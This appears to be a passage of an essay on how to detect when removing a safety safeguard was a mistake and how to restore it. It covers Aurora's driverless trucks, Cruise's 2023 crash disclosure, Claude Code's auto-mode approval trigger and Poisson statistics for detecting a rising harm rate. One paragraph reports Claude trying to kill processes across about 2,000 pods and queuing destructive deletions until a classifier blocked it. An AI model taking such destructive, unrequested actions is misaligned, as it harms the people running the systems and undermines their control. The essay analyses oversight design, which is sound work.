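Whether the person is an observer or a safety driver also affects how far the truck can go. John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance explained in Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) that legal limits on working hours apply to a safety driver who may have to take over, but not to an observer who doesn't interact with the vehicle. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, farther than one driver can legally go in a day. Aurora accepts that its observers are on duty and gives them breaks, but says the limits on driving time don't apply to them.

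Aurora counted nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, all but about 6,000 of them after the observers moved to the front. If the observers never touched the controls, those later miles are as informative about the software as miles in an empty cab. Otherwise, some of them were ordinary supervised miles. Publishing the number of times an observer took over would show which is true.

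Aurora eventually removed the observers by changing trucks. In late 2025, Trucking Dive reported that Aurora planned to launch a new fleet in the second quarter of 2026 that could run without what Urmson called a "partner requested observer". Aurora bought tractors made by another manufacturer, International, and hired the engineering company Roush to install backup systems and new hardware. Aurora (2026) announced the launch in July and said it had first completed a safety case for the new truck and hardware. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), a roadside specialist may still ride in the back on longer routes to help with breakdowns, but does not monitor the driving.

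Paccar's position hadn't changed. Its chief executive, Preston Feight, said on 28 July that the company had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time" (Transport Topics, *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now*, 2026). The next day, Urmson told investors that Aurora had 25 trucks in operation, only a handful of them new Internationals, and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026).

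There is little public evidence of what has happened since. *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45* (Herger, 2026), published on 1 October, includes an Uber Freight executive's video of what Herger described as a driverless Aurora truck. *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026), published ten days later, reported that some autonomous trucks in Texas had no backup driver. Both reports suggest that driverless trucking has continued, but they don't show how many of Aurora's trucks now run without an observer or whether the company is close to its target.

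If the concern really was about Paccar's parts, using a different truck was a sensible response. But it also meant Aurora no longer needed agreement from the company that had asked for the safeguard. Aurora judged the new truck ready based on its own safety case.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had to stop driverless service after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

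Cruise met regulators the next day, and the two sides later disagreed about how much of the video it had shown them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to show the full video but that internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, because they wanted regulators to draw their own conclusions from the video. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to federal regulators. In November 2024, it admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

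The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. It left the permit for testing with safety drivers in place, so Cruise could have kept its cars on California's roads that way. Instead, the company paused its driverless service nationwide two days later and then stopped supervised driving too. In December it cut about a quarter of its staff. Supervised driving resumed in Phoenix in May 2024 and later in other cities, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to carrying passengers without safety drivers.

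The department had the authority to restore the safeguard, but it depended on Cruise for the facts. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the complete video and driving logs within a day of any injury, along with a written account of everything the car did until it finally stopped.

A trigger based on the crash rate would not have helped here. When Cruise recalled its software in November 2023, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. But the collision exposed a design fault, because software that can pull over with a person under the car is unsafe however rarely this happens. A plan therefore also needs a list of single events serious enough to restore the safeguard at once, such as a car moving again after hitting a pedestrian.

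### An automatic return to manual approval

Claude Code returns to manual approval immediately and automatically after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Nobody has to admit that removing it earlier was a mistake. Anthropic describes the return as a response to an agent that can't make progress, so it is meant for stuck agents as well as dangerous ones.

Isolated false alarms should rarely set it off. With 0.4% of harmless actions blocked, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks. It could reach three blocks in a row much faster by retrying a harmless command that had been blocked.

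The trigger counts blocks regardless of how serious they are. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier stopped it. A single attempt like that is a better reason to bring in a person than three refused downloads, but one block doesn't set off the trigger.

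A worse problem is that the trigger depends on the classifier it is supposed to back up. Suppose an agent makes three dangerous attempts in a row and the classifier has an 83% chance of blocking each one. It would block all three, and so trigger the return to manual approval, 57% of the time. If an update to the classifier cut that 83% chance to 50%, the return would be triggered only 12.5% of the time. A weaker classifier therefore lets more harm through and also makes a return to manual approval less likely. The trigger should also count harm found by other means, such as a daily check of what agents deleted.

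Restoring manual approval could leave a user less protected than before, because paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands at permission prompts. A prompt may get more attention after hours without one, though nobody appears to have measured this.

Administrators can also turn auto mode off for a whole organisation with one setting. This lets a named person restore manual approval very quickly, but the organisation still has to decide which signal and trigger should prompt them to do so.

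### How slowly a worsening appears

Suppose a company has accepted one harmful event per 100,000 miles, and a fault doubles that rate. The company wants a test that detects the doubling 80% of the time and raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time.

Let m be the number of events expected during the test at the accepted rate. At the doubled rate, the company should expect 2m. If events are independent and happen at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. Using the normal curve as an approximation, the company keeps false alarms to 5% by setting the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above m. To detect 80% of doublings, the alarm must also be 0.842 standard deviations below 2m:

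m + 1.645√m = 2m − 0.842√(2m)

Dividing by √m and rearranging gives √m = 1.645 + 0.842√2 ≈ 2.84, so m ≈ 8. The company expects eight events in 800,000 miles at the accepted rate, so it has to drive roughly that far.

The normal curve is only approximate for such small numbers, and the company has to set its alarm at a whole number of events rather than at 12.65. The exact Poisson probabilities are slightly less favourable.

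| Miles driven | Alarm at | False alarm if the rate hasn't changed | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 13 events | 6.4% | 81% |
| 800,000 | 14 events | 3.4% | 73% |
| 910,000 | 15 events | 4.5% | 80% |

The 800,000-mile estimate is therefore about right if the company tolerates a few more false alarms, but meeting both targets takes about 910,000 miles. The company can restore the safeguard as soon as the thirteenth event happens, even if the test isn't finished. At the doubled rate, that would be after about 650,000 miles on average, and the fault would have caused about half of the 13 events.

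Aurora added about 190,000 driverless miles between January and June 2026. At that pace, 800,000 miles would take about two years. Waymo's fleet drove that far every day and a half in the spring. A larger fleet would reveal the problem much sooner, but just as many people would be harmed first, because the alarm depends on the number of events. If a death rate started at the human average and doubled, the change would take about 730 million miles to detect, or nearly four years at Waymo's spring pace.

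The company can detect larger increases much sooner. If the safeguard had caught 90% of errors, removing it would raise the rate tenfold. By raising the alarm at the second event, the company would detect this increase within 30,000 miles 80% of the time. It makes sense to run a short test like this straight after a removal, alongside a longer one. The company can also track something more common than injuries, such as hard braking. If hard braking normally happens once every 1,000 miles, a doubling takes only about 8,000 miles to detect, though hard braking may not rise and fall with injuries.

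If a company repeats the 800,000-mile test ten times with an alarm at 13 events, it has about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing changes. Managers who have seen two false alarms may hesitate to act on a third alarm. One remedy is to start with a limited response, such as putting safety drivers back in a tenth of the fleet while engineers examine the events.

### Staff, vehicles and software that have moved on

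In late 2025, Aurora had five driverless trucks regularly carrying customers' freight. If each ran 20 hours a day, keeping an observer in every cab would take about 18 people working 40 hours a week. With 200 trucks on the same schedule, it would take 700. If each observer cost $80,000 a year, the total would be $56 million a year, while Aurora expects revenue of $8 million in the last quarter of 2026. A company in that position would probably have to park most of its trucks if it put observers back, and a manager who knows this has a strong reason to wait for more evidence before doing so.

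Former safety drivers may have left or taken other jobs. Aurora has retrained some of its own as remote assistants, so moving them back into cabs would leave fewer people to answer the trucks' requests. Their skills also fade, because someone who has spent a year advising stationary trucks from an office hasn't practised catching a sudden swerve. Overdrive reported in February that Aurora still needed safety operators on routes it had not yet validated for driverless runs, which has kept some of these skills in use. A company without such routes could keep a small group of drivers in practice on a test track.

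Customers may also have come to depend on the benefits of removing the safeguard. Aurora says its trucks can roughly halve delivery times on long routes because they don't have to stop for a driver to rest. Putting back a safety driver would take away that advantage.

Some vehicles, such as Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's robotaxi, have no place for a safety driver, so their owners can only stop the cars or restrict where, when and how fast they drive. Tesla apparently put monitors back in the driver's seats of some Austin cars in January 2026, but those were ordinary Teslas rather than Cybercabs.

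A software update can make the evidence out of date without visibly changing the vehicle. Aurora made four software releases between its launch in April 2025 and February 2026. They added night driving, two long routes and driving in weather that had kept the fleet off the road about 40% of the time in 2025. The fleet drove about 250,000 miles on the first three releases. That is an average of about 83,000 miles per release, a tenth of what the test for a doubled rate requires.

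Counting events across an update can hide a change in their rate. Suppose a company drives 600,000 miles at the accepted rate, then releases an update that doubles the rate over the next 200,000 miles. It should expect ten events instead of eight, and the count has only a 21% chance of reaching 13, the alarm threshold. Starting a new count with each release avoids this, but a small fleet may never finish a test before the next update.

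A company can partly get around this by installing the update on half its vehicles and comparing them with the rest on the same roads in the same weeks. It can also put safety drivers back in some vehicles for the first weeks of each major release, while it still has trained drivers. If the new version does worse, going back to the old one may be quicker than finding hundreds of drivers, provided the old version still runs on the current hardware. Aurora can't assume that software it tested on its Peterbilts would work on the new Internationals, which have different sensors and computers.
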